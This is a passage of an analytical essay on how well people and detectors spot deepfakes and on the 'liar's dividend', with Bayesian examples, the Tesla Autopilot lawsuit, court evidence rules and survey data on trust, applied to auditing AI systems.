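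People rely less than AI detectors on fine detail, which may be why they cope better with poor recordings. *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors. On videos of everyday activities filmed with phones, the detectors' accuracy was 0.537, close to chance, while people's was 0.784. People tended to miss high-quality fakes, while detectors tended to flag authentic videos as fake.

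People also draw on everyday knowledge. One of Tan and colleagues' synthetic images showed burnt toast served with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way. Four general-purpose AI models that accept images all judged it real, and one model's explanation cited the natural lighting and texture.

Detectors can also find traces that people cannot see. Participants in Shykula and colleagues' study flagged 25.2 per cent of the clips that the generator LTX 2.3 made from still images, almost the same as the 24.0 per cent of genuine clips they flagged. Yet three detectors scored between 0.795 and 0.838 on the same generator's clips. Training generators on ratings of realism may widen this gap, because raters can only penalise flaws they notice.

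Some automated systems are not prone to false alarms. The four general-purpose models in Tan and colleagues' study, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, accepted all 200 genuine photographs as real but missed 56 per cent of the synthetic images on average. Three of them were better than people at ranking synthetic images as more suspicious than genuine ones. Gemini 3 Flash ranked them correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for people. Its main problem was that its threshold for calling an image synthetic was too high. A developer could lower the threshold, though this would cause some false alarms. People would gain little from a different threshold, because their main problem was telling the images apart. Newer models have since replaced these and may make different mistakes.

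Specialised detectors are also weak partly because their training data is old. Shykula and colleagues retrained one on clips from a single recent generator, and its AUC rose to at least 0.93 on three commercial generators that were not in its training data. But retraining on a different generator's clips made the detector slightly worse on average, so developers cannot count on an update to help.

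### Combining people, detectors and communities

If people and detectors make different mistakes, using both should help. Suppose an evaluator rejects a photograph whenever a participant from Tan and colleagues' study or Gemini 3 Flash flags it. If their errors are independent for images from the same generator, the evaluator would catch about 80 per cent of the synthetic images, compared with 65 per cent using the person alone. The evaluator would reject no more genuine images than with the person alone, because the model flagged none.

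The gain would be smallest for images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, where the evaluator most needs it, with the share caught rising only from 48.5 to about 56 per cent. The pair would still reject 36 per cent of genuine photographs. Adding more models would help less than it would if their errors were independent, because all four missed the same 38.8 per cent of synthetic images, about four times the share that independent errors would produce. On 15.2 per cent of images, most people and most models were both wrong.

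The order of the human and AI judgments may also matter. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* notes that a detector's mistakes can lead people to the wrong answer, much as AI verdicts misled the raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours collecting the two judgments independently, then combining them.

Groups of people can also outperform individuals. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) averaged viewers' ratings of each video and reported a mean AUC of 0.931, higher than any detector it tested. Nearly all the videos people called fake were fake, but they missed about 29 per cent of the deepfakes.

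Pooling people's judgments fails when most of them are misled in the same way. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people listened to eight genuine and eight AI-generated recordings in the style of scam calls, and their ability to tell the two apart was close to zero. Most listeners took six of the AI voices for human and five of the human voices for AI, so a majority vote would have been right on at most five of the 16 recordings.

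Members of the Reddit community r/RealOrAI vote on whether something is AI-generated and must explain why they think it is. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) examined 285 posts whose posters knew the answer and later revealed it. The community's view, which a bot summarised before the answer appeared, was right 72.3 per cent of the time. The community missed 24 of 119 AI-generated items and mistook 55 of 166 genuine ones for AI-generated, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.27 and a $c$ of −0.20.

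Accuracy was 85 per cent on the 27 posts where at least four people gave a reasoned verdict, but only 45 per cent on the 20 posts where three did. These samples are small, and posts that attract more explanations may be easier to judge. Over the year, the odds that the community would call a genuine post AI-generated rose by about 16 per cent a month. Its detection of AI posts seems to have improved at a similar rate, so overall accuracy did not change significantly, which suggests that people mainly became more suspicious rather than better at telling the two apart.

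Tracing an item to its source, for example with a reverse image search, may be the community habit most useful to an investigator. Only 3.9 per cent of individual explanations mentioned doing this, compared with 20.6 per cent of the bot's summaries. Elmas takes this as a sign that discussion brings out the best evidence. The comparison is imperfect because most of the summaries came from posts where nobody knew the answer, and the rules for the other posts discouraged people from revealing it.

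### What investigators can do that viewers cannot

Participants in most of these experiments saw an isolated clip or photograph. They had no case file, could not question whoever supplied the item, and usually knew that some items were fake. In several studies, exactly half were. An auditor would normally expect a much smaller share. If 5 per cent of the photographs were fake, only about 9 per cent of those that Tan and colleagues' participants rejected would be fake.

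Looking for longer does not reliably improve accuracy. In Tan and colleagues' study, 72.0 per cent of the fastest fifth of answers were right, compared with 60.6 per cent of the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes each. People probably spent longer on harder images. Pavão found that accuracy improved as people looked for longer, but they spent only about seven seconds on each image on average.

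Technical expertise may not help much either. Liu and colleagues' 13 AI specialists caught only a third of the fakes, while the students caught 45 per cent. But the group was small and judged 22 clips, and its members were graduate students and industry researchers, whose work may not involve authenticating recordings.

Professional investigators have better methods than inspecting a recording more closely. They can ask for the original file, find other footage of the same event, compare the recording with documents and testimony, and establish who has handled it. Tan and colleagues point out that courts usually rely on such evidence, which their experiment left out. Their results therefore better indicate how a hurried claims handler or a user would perform than how a court would.

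Accounts from people who handle evidence support the same conclusion. Tan and colleagues cite press reports on refund scams in which online platforms and service centres indicated they could not tell whether customers' photographs were AI-generated. Staff handling such claims often have little time and rarely see the damaged goods. A California court, however, rejected an AI-generated video that purported to show a real witness, and imposed sanctions for its submission. Neither account gives an error rate, and a court's failures are harder to count than its successes because an undetected fake leaves no record of the mistake.

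How much these methods help in AI oversight depends on who controls the evidence. Several people may see a crash on a public street, and several cameras may record it. But a screenshot of a private chat may exist in only one copy, and a company under investigation may hold the only recording of an internal test. A reverse image search would find nothing for the screenshot or the recording, so the investigator would need records from the service that produced the chat or the system that ran the test.

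## The liar's dividend: dismissing genuine evidence as fake

Investigators who cannot tell from a recording whether it is genuine usually ask the people involved, and anyone it incriminates has a reason to call it fake. In a 2019 paper, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of dismissing genuine evidence as fake the *liar's dividend*. They wrote that as people learn about deepfakes, the public will be "primed to doubt the authenticity of real audio and video evidence" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2023).

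People can dispute a recording without lying. Someone may sincerely but wrongly believe that an old or edited recording of them is fake, and an evaluator may have good reason to doubt a recording before anyone disputes it. A liar who calls a recording a deepfake offers an explanation for why it exists, which a plain denial like "I never said that" does not. That explanation becomes more believable as deepfakes become more common.

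### How much a denial should change an evaluator's mind

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a denial should lower belief in a recording. Suppose an evaluator starts out 90 per cent sure that a recording is genuine. The person it shows would call it fake 95 per cent of the time if it were fake. They would also call it fake 60 per cent of the time if it were genuine, because lying costs little and may work. These figures are invented, but they show how the calculation goes. Once the person has called the recording fake, the probability that it is genuine is

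$$P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{denial})=\frac{0.6\times 0.9}{0.6\times 0.9+0.95\times 0.1}=\frac{0.54}{0.635}\approx 0.85$$

The denial lowers the evaluator's belief that the recording is genuine by only five percentage points, because people deny genuine recordings nearly two-thirds as often as they deny fake ones. If they denied both equally often, a denial should not change that belief at all.

If the evaluator instead starts at 50 per cent, perhaps because fakes of this kind have become common, the same denial lowers belief to 39 per cent. Of the fall from 90 to 39, the lower starting point accounts for 40 points and the denial for 11. A liar who faces a careful evaluator therefore benefits mainly from the doubt that other people's fakes have already created.

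Evaluators may lose more confidence than this that a recording is genuine. A fall from 90 to 60 per cent after a denial would be reasonable only if people were six times as likely to deny a fake recording as a genuine one, which would mean that only about 16 per cent of people lie about genuine recordings. An evaluator who thinks 60 per cent of people lie about them, and whose confidence still falls that far, is giving the denial too much weight.

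An organisation might try to avoid these judgments by discarding every recording that its subject disputes. With the first set of figures, it would discard 540 genuine recordings out of 1,000 to remove 95 fakes. Once people learned of the policy, more of them would dispute genuine recordings, and the organisation would lose even more genuine evidence.

Penalising false denials works better. Suppose the threat of a penalty cut the share of people who deny genuine recordings from 60 to 10 per cent. The remaining denials would deserve more weight, and a denial would lower an evaluator's belief that the recording was genuine from 90 to 49 per cent. Independent evidence also helps. Suppose the evaluator whose belief had fallen to 39 per cent then found a witness whose account was 20 times as likely if the recording was genuine as if it was fake. That belief would rise to about 93 per cent.

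### Experiments with politicians' denials

According to *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, by Grohmann, Halle and Appel, only one earlier series of experiments had tested whether such lies work. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) ran those five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real incident in which one of four former politicians had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. All five experiments used written reports, and two also used video.

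In four of the experiments, some participants then read a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story misinformation. In one version the politician stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and in another the politician blamed political opponents. The other participants saw no reply.

Both versions raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations when the evidence was a written report. In the first experiment, the share of participants who would not support the politician fell from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. When the evidence was a video, only one of four comparisons showed a gain. It came from the version that blamed opponents, and it was smaller than the gains with written reports in the same experiment. That experiment took place in November 2022, just after national elections, when partisan feeling may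 have been unusually strong.

It is unclear whether the replies worked by changing what people believed. Three experiments found no significant effect on belief in the story. Another asked more directly whether the politician had really made the remark, and the share who thought so fell from 44 per cent to 35 or 36 per cent. A careful reasoner might have reacted similarly, since the denial in the example above would lower someone's confidence in a story from 44 per cent to 33 per cent.

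It is also uncertain whether alleging misinformation works better than a plain denial. In the one experiment that compared them, politicians who alleged misinformation earned more support than those who apologized, but not significantly more than those who simply denied the remark. Some evidence suggested that fact-checking the politician's claim removed the benefit.

Grohmann and colleagues thought it was too early to conclude that genuine video could withstand such claims. Early in 2024 they showed a German sample of 182 people a real video of an American state politician slurring a speech, either Dade Phelan of Texas or Robin Comey of Connecticut. They asked participants to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake, and gave ratings from 1 to 7:

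| Average rating | After deepfake claim | After apology |
|---|---|---|
| Phelan's leadership ability | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Comey's leadership ability | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Phelan's video manipulated | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Comey's video manipulated | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The deepfake claim produced better leadership ratings and more doubt about the video, but doubt was also high without the claim. Participants who had read Phelan's apology still gave his video an average rating of 4.09, where 4 meant "undecided". Their uncertainty about a recording that Phelan himself had acknowledged suggests that many had little confidence in the video to begin with.

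The two studies' different baselines may explain much of their disagreement over video. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno compared a denial with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms the evidence. In the Bayes example, a denial lowers belief from 90 to 85 per cent, but belief rises to 99 per cent if the subject does not call the recording fake. The gap between the two responses is therefore 14 points, although the denial lowered belief by only five.

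An apology also admits misconduct, which probably lowers ratings of leadership. Grohmann and colleagues link only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings to the belief that the video was manipulated. Much of the apparent dividend may therefore have come from the apology lowering ratings.

Grohmann and colleagues point to familiarity as another difference. Participants in the American experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have come across before. Few of the German participants would have known either state politician. They were also listening for slurred speech in English, which may have left them less sure of what they had heard. The sample was small, and nearly two-thirds were students.

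Neither study found that a deepfake claim significantly lowered general trust in the media, except that American participants reported somewhat less trust after an allegation of misinformation than after an apology. As in most of the detection experiments, participants could not look for the original or question anyone. The results therefore apply better to people who read a company's denial in the news than to an auditor investigating it.

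### The Tesla Autopilot lawsuit

On 23 March 2018 Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died when his Tesla Model X hit a concrete barrier on a California highway while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. His family sued the following year, accusing Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, of repeatedly exaggerating what the system could do (Fortune, *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer*, 2024). Tesla blamed Huang, saying he had been playing a video game instead of driving.

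Musk's public statements mattered because they could have shaped what drivers expected of the car. In a motion that Tesla's lawyer reproduced in *Declaration of Lauren O. Miller in Support of Tesla, Inc.’s Motion*, the family argued that he had been the main spokesman for Autopilot's abilities and safety. In a 2016 conference interview quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Attorneys Claim Deepfake Defense in Tesla Autopilot Case*, Musk called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem" and said that two Tesla models could already drive themselves more safely than a person.

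In August 2022 the family asked Tesla to confirm that Musk had made various recorded statements. Such requests are routine in American civil cases and spare each side from proving undisputed facts at trial. Tesla replied that it could neither admit nor deny that the recordings were authentic. In February 2023 the court ordered Tesla to inquire further and suggested that it ask Musk.

In an April court filing, Tesla (2023) said it had since sent Musk the recordings, but he had kept no notes or copies and could not recall the details. Tesla again declined to admit or deny their authenticity. It argued that Musk, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes, including a fake TED Talk about cryptocurrency, and that a recording does not by itself prove that an event took place. Yet it also told the family that it "does not expect the file has been altered or manipulated".

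Judge Evette Pennypacker called Tesla's position "deeply troubling" and wrote that it would let Musk and other famous people say whatever they liked in public, then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake". At a hearing on 27 April, Tesla's lawyer said that the company had not meant to suggest the videos were deepfakes, and that it had raised the issue because deepfakes now exist (Nayak and O'Kane, 2023, *Elon Musk’s lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety*).

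Pennypacker ordered Musk to testify under oath for up to three hours by video link. The family's lawyers could ask only whether he was the person in the recordings and had made the statements. She refused to penalise Tesla, finding that it had made efforts to answer. Under her order, Musk could be prosecuted for a false denial, since lying under oath is a crime.

She also ordered the family to identify where they had found each recording. Tesla had asked for this several times and the family had refused. In May they supplied web addresses for all but one recording, and Tesla compared the online versions with the files it had been given. In a later filing, Tesla (2023) said it could now admit the recordings' authenticity and asked the court to cancel Musk's testimony as unnecessary, but the family would not withdraw their demand for his testimony. The case settled for an undisclosed sum in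 April 2024, the day before the trial was due to start.

Tesla never asserted that any particular recording was fake, so the case is not strictly an example of the liar's dividend. The company used the possibility of forgery to avoid confirming evidence it did not expect to be forged. The recordings stayed in dispute for about nine months after the family's first request, and the family's lawyer told the judge that the exchanges had been "very consuming". But the family also prolonged the dispute, because a list of web addresses was enough to resolve most of it.

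### How courts handle disputed recordings

Other courts have refused to exclude a recording merely because deepfakes exist. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, in which the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a sexual abuse conviction that rested partly on a video. Police had never found the device that made the video and could not trace the file's history. The defendant argued that someone could have fabricated it with AI.

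The victim had recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The court held that this was enough for a jury to find the video authentic, even without a witness to the filming. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had altered this video. In terms of the Bayes example, the deepfakes were a general reason to start from a lower belief that the video was authentic, but the victim's testimony was strong evidence that it was.

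Canadian judges have received similar advice. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, summarises guidance that warns against both accepting fabricated evidence and letting people dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Under the guidance, judges should consider a claim of forgery but not accept it just because the technology exists. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

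A rule requiring strong proof of forgery would hurt people incriminated by fakes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that were used to indict someone. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication came out in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI. At first, the accused may have had little to offer except a denial, just as a liar would.

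Few judges have faced such claims so far. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that 15 of 931 surveyed judges (1.6 per cent) had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake. The figure does not separate true claims from false ones. It also leaves out fakes that nobody challenged and genuine recordings that lawyers decided not to use because they expected a challenge.

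American evidence law leaves most of these decisions to people's judgment. The judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a jury to find a recording authentic, and the jury decides whether it is. According to a forthcoming article presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), this arrangement assumes that people can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough, or at least know when they cannot. The detection experiments give little support for the assumption that people can tell the difference. The Iowa case suggests a partial answer, since the court relied on what the victim recognised and did not need anyone to spot signs of AI.

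The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence has treated AI as two separate problems. The first is output that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a program's comparison of two artworks. A proposed Rule 707 would require such evidence to meet roughly the same reliability standards as expert testimony. In May 2026, the committee reported that it had revised the proposal but did not recommend acting on it yet (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The law firm Proskauer notes that the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for further study in June.

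A draft rule, 901(c), addresses disputes over whether a recording is a deepfake, which Rule 707 would not settle. Furman's committee put that problem off to its next meeting. Under a 2025 version of the draft, anyone who alleged that AI had fabricated an item would first have to offer enough evidence for a court to find that it had. If they did, the side relying on the item would have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a stricter test than the usual one.

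The first step would stop a party from forcing an inquiry with an unsupported allegation, so it would have blocked the argument in *Amyda*. It would be hardest on someone facing a good forgery who has no access to the original file or to the person who made it. For now, federal courts decide case by case. The law firm Baker Botts reports that a federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, said in June that it did not plan to issue standing orders on AI.

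### Disputed evidence about AI systems

In the Tesla case, a company that operates an automated system disputed recordings of interviews. It did not dispute evidence of the crash itself, and it used the car's own data to argue that Huang's hands had often been off the wheel. One lawsuit cannot show how often AI developers or operators dismiss genuine evidence of an incident as fake.

AI companies would have the opportunity to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Much of the evidence about AI systems is written, in the form of chat transcripts, logs and leaked documents, and in the American experiments false claims of misinformation worked best against written reports. An auditor would look more closely than the participants in those experiments did, but a reporter or regulator deciding whether to open an investigation may have only a screenshot and the company's reply.

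A developer differs from a politician in one important respect, because it often holds the records that could settle the question. Suppose a user publishes a screenshot of a dangerous answer, and a regulator thinks it as likely to be genuine as fake. As before, the developer would call it fake 95 per cent of the time if it were, and 60 per cent of the time if it were genuine. If it is fake, the developer can back 80 per cent of its denials with records of the real conversation. The regulator then receives a denial *without* records. The probability that the screenshot is genuine is

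$$\frac{0.6\times 0.5}{0.6\times 0.5+0.95\times 0.2\times 0.5}\approx 0.76$$

The unsupported denial should make the regulator more confident that the screenshot is genuine, because a developer with good evidence against it would usually have produced that evidence. How much more confident depends on how likely the developer is to be able to produce the records. It may have deleted them, or privacy law may forbid their release. If the developer could support only 20 per cent of its truthful denials, an unsupported one would only slightly reduce the regulator's belief that the screenshot is fake, from 50 to 44 per cent.

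The calculation also assumes that a developer would not forge or edit its records to discredit a genuine screenshot. A regulator can ask for the records privately, which weakens the privacy objection, but it would still need a way to check that nobody had changed them.

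## Declining trust and general suspicion

People who have heard for years that fakes are everywhere may doubt a recording, a log or an audit report before anyone has challenged it. This suspicion is general, unlike that of a regulator who doubts a screenshot because a developer has disputed it. In the earlier example of a disputed recording, prior doubt reduced the recording's credibility far more than the denial did.

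Falling trust isn't always a loss, though, because some sources deserve less trust than they get.

### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

*Trust* is how readily someone relies on a source. *Trustworthiness* here means the share of a source's reports that are true. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches trustworthiness, for example when someone is 90 per cent confident in reports from a source that is right 90 per cent of the time.

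Suppose an auditor gets reports about an AI system from two contractors. Ninety per cent of the first contractor's reports are true, but only 30 per cent of the second's. The auditor cannot tell a true report from a false one, so believes a share $t$ of them and treats the rest as false. If a share $q$ of a contractor's reports are true, the auditor judges correctly in a share

$$tq + (1-t)(1-q)$$

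of cases. Cutting $t$ from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the auditor's accuracy on the good contractor's reports from 82 to 58 per cent. The same cut raises accuracy on the bad contractor's reports from 34 to 46 per cent.

General suspicion lowers trust in both contractors. In this example, it improves the auditor's accuracy only if fewer than a third of the reports come from the reliable contractor. An auditor who knew each contractor's record could believe everything from the reliable one, and be right 90 per cent of the time, and disbelieve everything from the other, and be right 70 per cent of the time.

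*Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (2023) describes truth-default theory, which holds that people presume others are honest until something triggers suspicion, such as an inconsistency or a suspected motive to lie. This presumption serves them well as long as most of what they hear is true. They have little else to rely on, because they are poor at telling lies from true statements. In a large review of lie-detection experiments, people correctly identified 61 per cent of true statements and 47 per cent of lies, a sensitivity ($d'$) of only about 0.2.

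### What surveys show

The Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report surveyed almost 100,000 people online in 48 countries and territories. Of those surveyed, 37 per cent said they trusted the news, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. Trust fell in 29 of the 48, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru. In the Philippines it dropped ten points to 28 per cent, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Fewer Filipinos believe the news* (2026).

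Since the 1970s, Gallup has asked Americans, in similar wording, how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". In September 2025, 28 per cent answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S*. The figure was 31 per cent a year earlier, 40 per cent five years earlier and between 68 and 72 per cent in the 1970s. Trust also differs widely by party, and only 8 per cent of Republicans gave either answer, according to Semafor's *Americans’ trust in media hits new low, poll finds* (2025).

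People trust chatbots even less than they trust the news. In the Reuters survey, about a fifth of people said they trusted chatbots' answers, and in the United Kingdom only 6 per cent did, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026). Yet the share using chatbots for news each week rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year. These figures measure trust in chatbots' answers, and someone could distrust the answers but believe what the company says about its safety tests, or the reverse.

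None of these surveys measure how accurate the news was, so they cannot show whether trust is better or worse calibrated than it used to be. They also record a general attitude, which may be a poor guide to what people do with a particular report. Campante, Durante and colleagues, in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, ran a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that drew some readers' attention to AI-generated misinformation. These readers' concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and their trust in the news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1. But their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5 per cent just afterwards. Five months later, 1.1 per cent more of them were still subscribers, which corresponds to about a third fewer cancellations.

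In Campante and colleagues' model, a reliable source becomes more valuable as misinformation spreads, even to readers who trust everything a little less. Auditors with a good record might benefit in the same way, though nobody has tested that.

### What warnings do to belief in genuine items

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) tested whether general warnings about deepfakes make people doubt real videos. In the first of two experiments, 1,396 Americans watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version of it. Some people in each group read a warning above the video that deepfakes can make people appear to say things they never said. Everyone then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they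 agreed that the video was a deepfake.

The warning raised agreement by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who saw no warning could not tell the two versions apart, and the warning did not help. In signal detection terms, it shifted the criterion and left sensitivity near zero.

The second experiment used genuine footage from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the promise could easily have seemed fake. The same warning raised the share who thought the video was a deepfake from 24.2 to 34.6 per cent. It also lowered the share who later said Romney had at some point supported women's access to abortion, by 14.1 percentage points.

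The warning appeared immediately above the video, so it probably had a larger effect than a news story read a month earlier would have. Ternovski and colleagues also point out that political deepfakes were uncommon in 2020, and that people who see them often might react less.

Deepfakes may also cause doubt in viewers who have received no warning about them. Ternovski and colleagues note that their results fit Vaccari and Chadwick's 2020 conclusion that deepfakes increase uncertainty. In the 2020 study, about 36 per cent of the British participants who saw a fake clip of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump were unsure whether Obama had ever made the remark, compared with 27.5 per cent of those whose version revealed that it was fake. The unsure participants trusted news on social media slightly less. Every group in the study saw a deepfake, and no one was asked to judge a genuine video. *Seeing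 Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) reports that realistic AI videos disrupt people's confidence in authentic ones.

People who are looking for a fake tend to find something wrong with genuine footage. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which people who saw only genuine videos reported something unusual almost as often as people who also saw a deepfake. When asked to pick the deepfake out of five videos, 21.6 per cent chose correctly, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flaws deepfakes leave in a video influence how credible people find it. A genuine recording from a cheap camera may have similar flaws and could lose credibility because of them.

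Warnings about written misinformation can have a similar effect. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* reports an experiment in which 1,305 Americans read one of several short articles and then rated the credibility of four true news headlines from 0 to 100. People who had read that misinformation was a widespread threat rated the headlines as less credible than did people who had read about the restoration of a painting. Reading an article containing misinformation also lowered the ratings, mainly when the article denied that humans cause climate change. A false article followed by a fact-check had no significant effect.

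Because all the headlines were true, the experiment could show only the cost of a warning. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, measured costs and benefits together. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong mock Facebook posts of six kinds, or none of them, and then asked how accurate several true and false claims were. The table gives the change in average ratings in the United States, where a dash means that the change was not significant:

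| Posts | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stresses who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check that stresses the claim itself | −0.37 | – |
| Tips for spotting false news | −0.14 | – |
| Tips for spotting biased news | – | −0.10 |
| News about misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| The same, adding that misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | −0.13 |

Only the two fact-checks significantly widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims. In Poland, the fact-checks again lowered belief in false claims. But four of the six kinds of post lowered belief in true claims, and news about misinformation made people worse at telling true claims from false ones. None of the posts had a significant effect in Hong Kong, where the participants were younger.

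Hoes and colleagues write in their abstract that all the interventions reduced belief in false information, but their results by country support only a weaker claim. Most of the posts did not change people's trust in institutions, and Grohmann and colleagues found no significant fall in media trust after a false deepfake claim. Someone can become more doubtful about a particular item without trusting journalists or scientists less.

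These effects may not last. They had all disappeared when Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later. A warning may also have no effect even at first. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports on an experiment with fabricated videos of politicians in which media literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect.

The experiments on warnings tested only a single warning in a survey, which is very different from years of headlines. Repeated exposure could keep suspicion high even if each warning wears off within days. The Reddit community that votes on whether posts are AI-generated encounters suspected fakes all the time, and over a year it became steadily more likely to misjudge genuine posts.

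### How serious is misinformation?

Some researchers think alarm about misinformation does more damage than the misinformation itself. Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier have argued that people seldom encounter false news and would gain more from believing reliable news than from rejecting false news. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* cites their simulation, along with studies estimating that misinformation makes up less than 1 per cent of people's news diets.

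When only a small share of news is false, a slight rise in belief in true items can correct more mistakes than ending all belief in false ones. Suppose someone reads 1,000 news items, ten of them false, and believes 60 per cent of the true items and 30 per cent of the false ones. They hold three false beliefs and have rejected 396 true items. A campaign that ended all belief in the false items would correct three mistakes, while one that raised belief in the true items by one percentage point would correct about ten.

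The American results from Hoes and colleagues show how common false claims would have to be for each message to do more good than harm. Suppose that a point of lost belief in a true claim is as bad as a point of lost belief in a false claim is good. A message that lowers ratings of false claims by $a$ and of true claims by $b$ is worth sending only if the share of claims that are false exceeds

$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

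This share is about 23 per cent for the fact-check that stresses who made the claim and about 47 per cent for news about misinformation. The second figure is far above any estimate of how much false news people read.

The argument is strong for the general public but weaker for evaluators, because the material they judge is more likely to be false or misleading than a random sample of the news. A rater checks answers from a model that may be wrong a quarter of the time, as GPT-4 was in the study with freelancers, and an auditor receives documents from a company that wants to pass. Counting all errors equally also makes less sense in an audit, because a forged log that hides a dangerous failure would do far more harm than one mistaken belief about a news story.

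Raters may also encounter unreliable sources more often than most readers do, because they search for doubtful claims. In the American search experiments, such searches often led to unreliable sites.

Evidence since 2025 does not settle the dispute. AI-written text has spread across the web and fake video has become harder to recognise, which weakens the claim that most fakes are too crude to matter. But much AI-written text is accurate, and a larger supply of fakes does not mean people see or believe more of them. *Echoes of Doubt*, which studies lessons about generative AI and news, also says that people encounter misinformation less often than commonly assumed. For this, it relies on a 2022 paper by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, which predates today's video generators.

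Studies of deepfakes' effects have also produced mixed results. In the experiment that PsyPost describes, the damage to politicians' reputations had mostly faded within a week, and seeing the fakes repeatedly did not make their claims more believable. Both results fit the sceptics' view. A third result fits it less well: fact-checks lowered belief in the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) found that a deepfake could still influence people who believed a warning that it was fake. An evaluator who correctly rejects a forged recording may therefore still think worse of whoever appears in it.

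I think the sceptics are probably right that general alarm is a poor way to protect the public, but we can't infer much from their figures about how often a particular auditor or rater will encounter a forgery.

### When evaluators reject sound evidence

At least one official has treated genuine footage as fake. Police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping, to get them removed from their squad. Video forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the footage. Ternovski and colleagues cite a report in which the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye". Investigators, like survey participants, can make this mistake, though one case cannot show how common it is.

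Someone investigating an AI system could wrongly reject evidence in the same way. If they reject evidence of a failure, such as a recording of a delivery robot hitting someone, the operator may keep using a dangerous system. This is an inference, because the experiments measured suspicion of political videos and news claims among people with no power to investigate. Doubt may instead lead an investigator to check the evidence more carefully, though a rater with two minutes for each answer has less chance to do so.

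Evaluators may also reject sound evidence that a system behaves safely. A regulator who assumes that all developers doctor their test results will treat a careful developer no better than a dishonest one. The careful developer then gains little from running honest tests, unless it can let outsiders verify them. This too is an inference. Some scepticism is still reasonable, because developers choose which tests to report.

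Suspicious raters would mostly reject correct answers, which harms training more if they doubt some kinds of answer more than others. The Romney experiment gives some reason to expect such uneven doubt, since the genuine footage people doubted showed something surprising about him. A true answer that surprises the rater could earn less reward than a familiar mistake.

### When the public or officials do not believe auditors

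An audit has little effect if the people who must act on it do not believe it. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that an AI system has a serious fault and that it doesn't. An auditor who reports a fault in 90 per cent of faulty systems and 5 per cent of sound ones says that this system is faulty. The official should now be about 95 per cent sure, since

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.05}\approx 0.95$$

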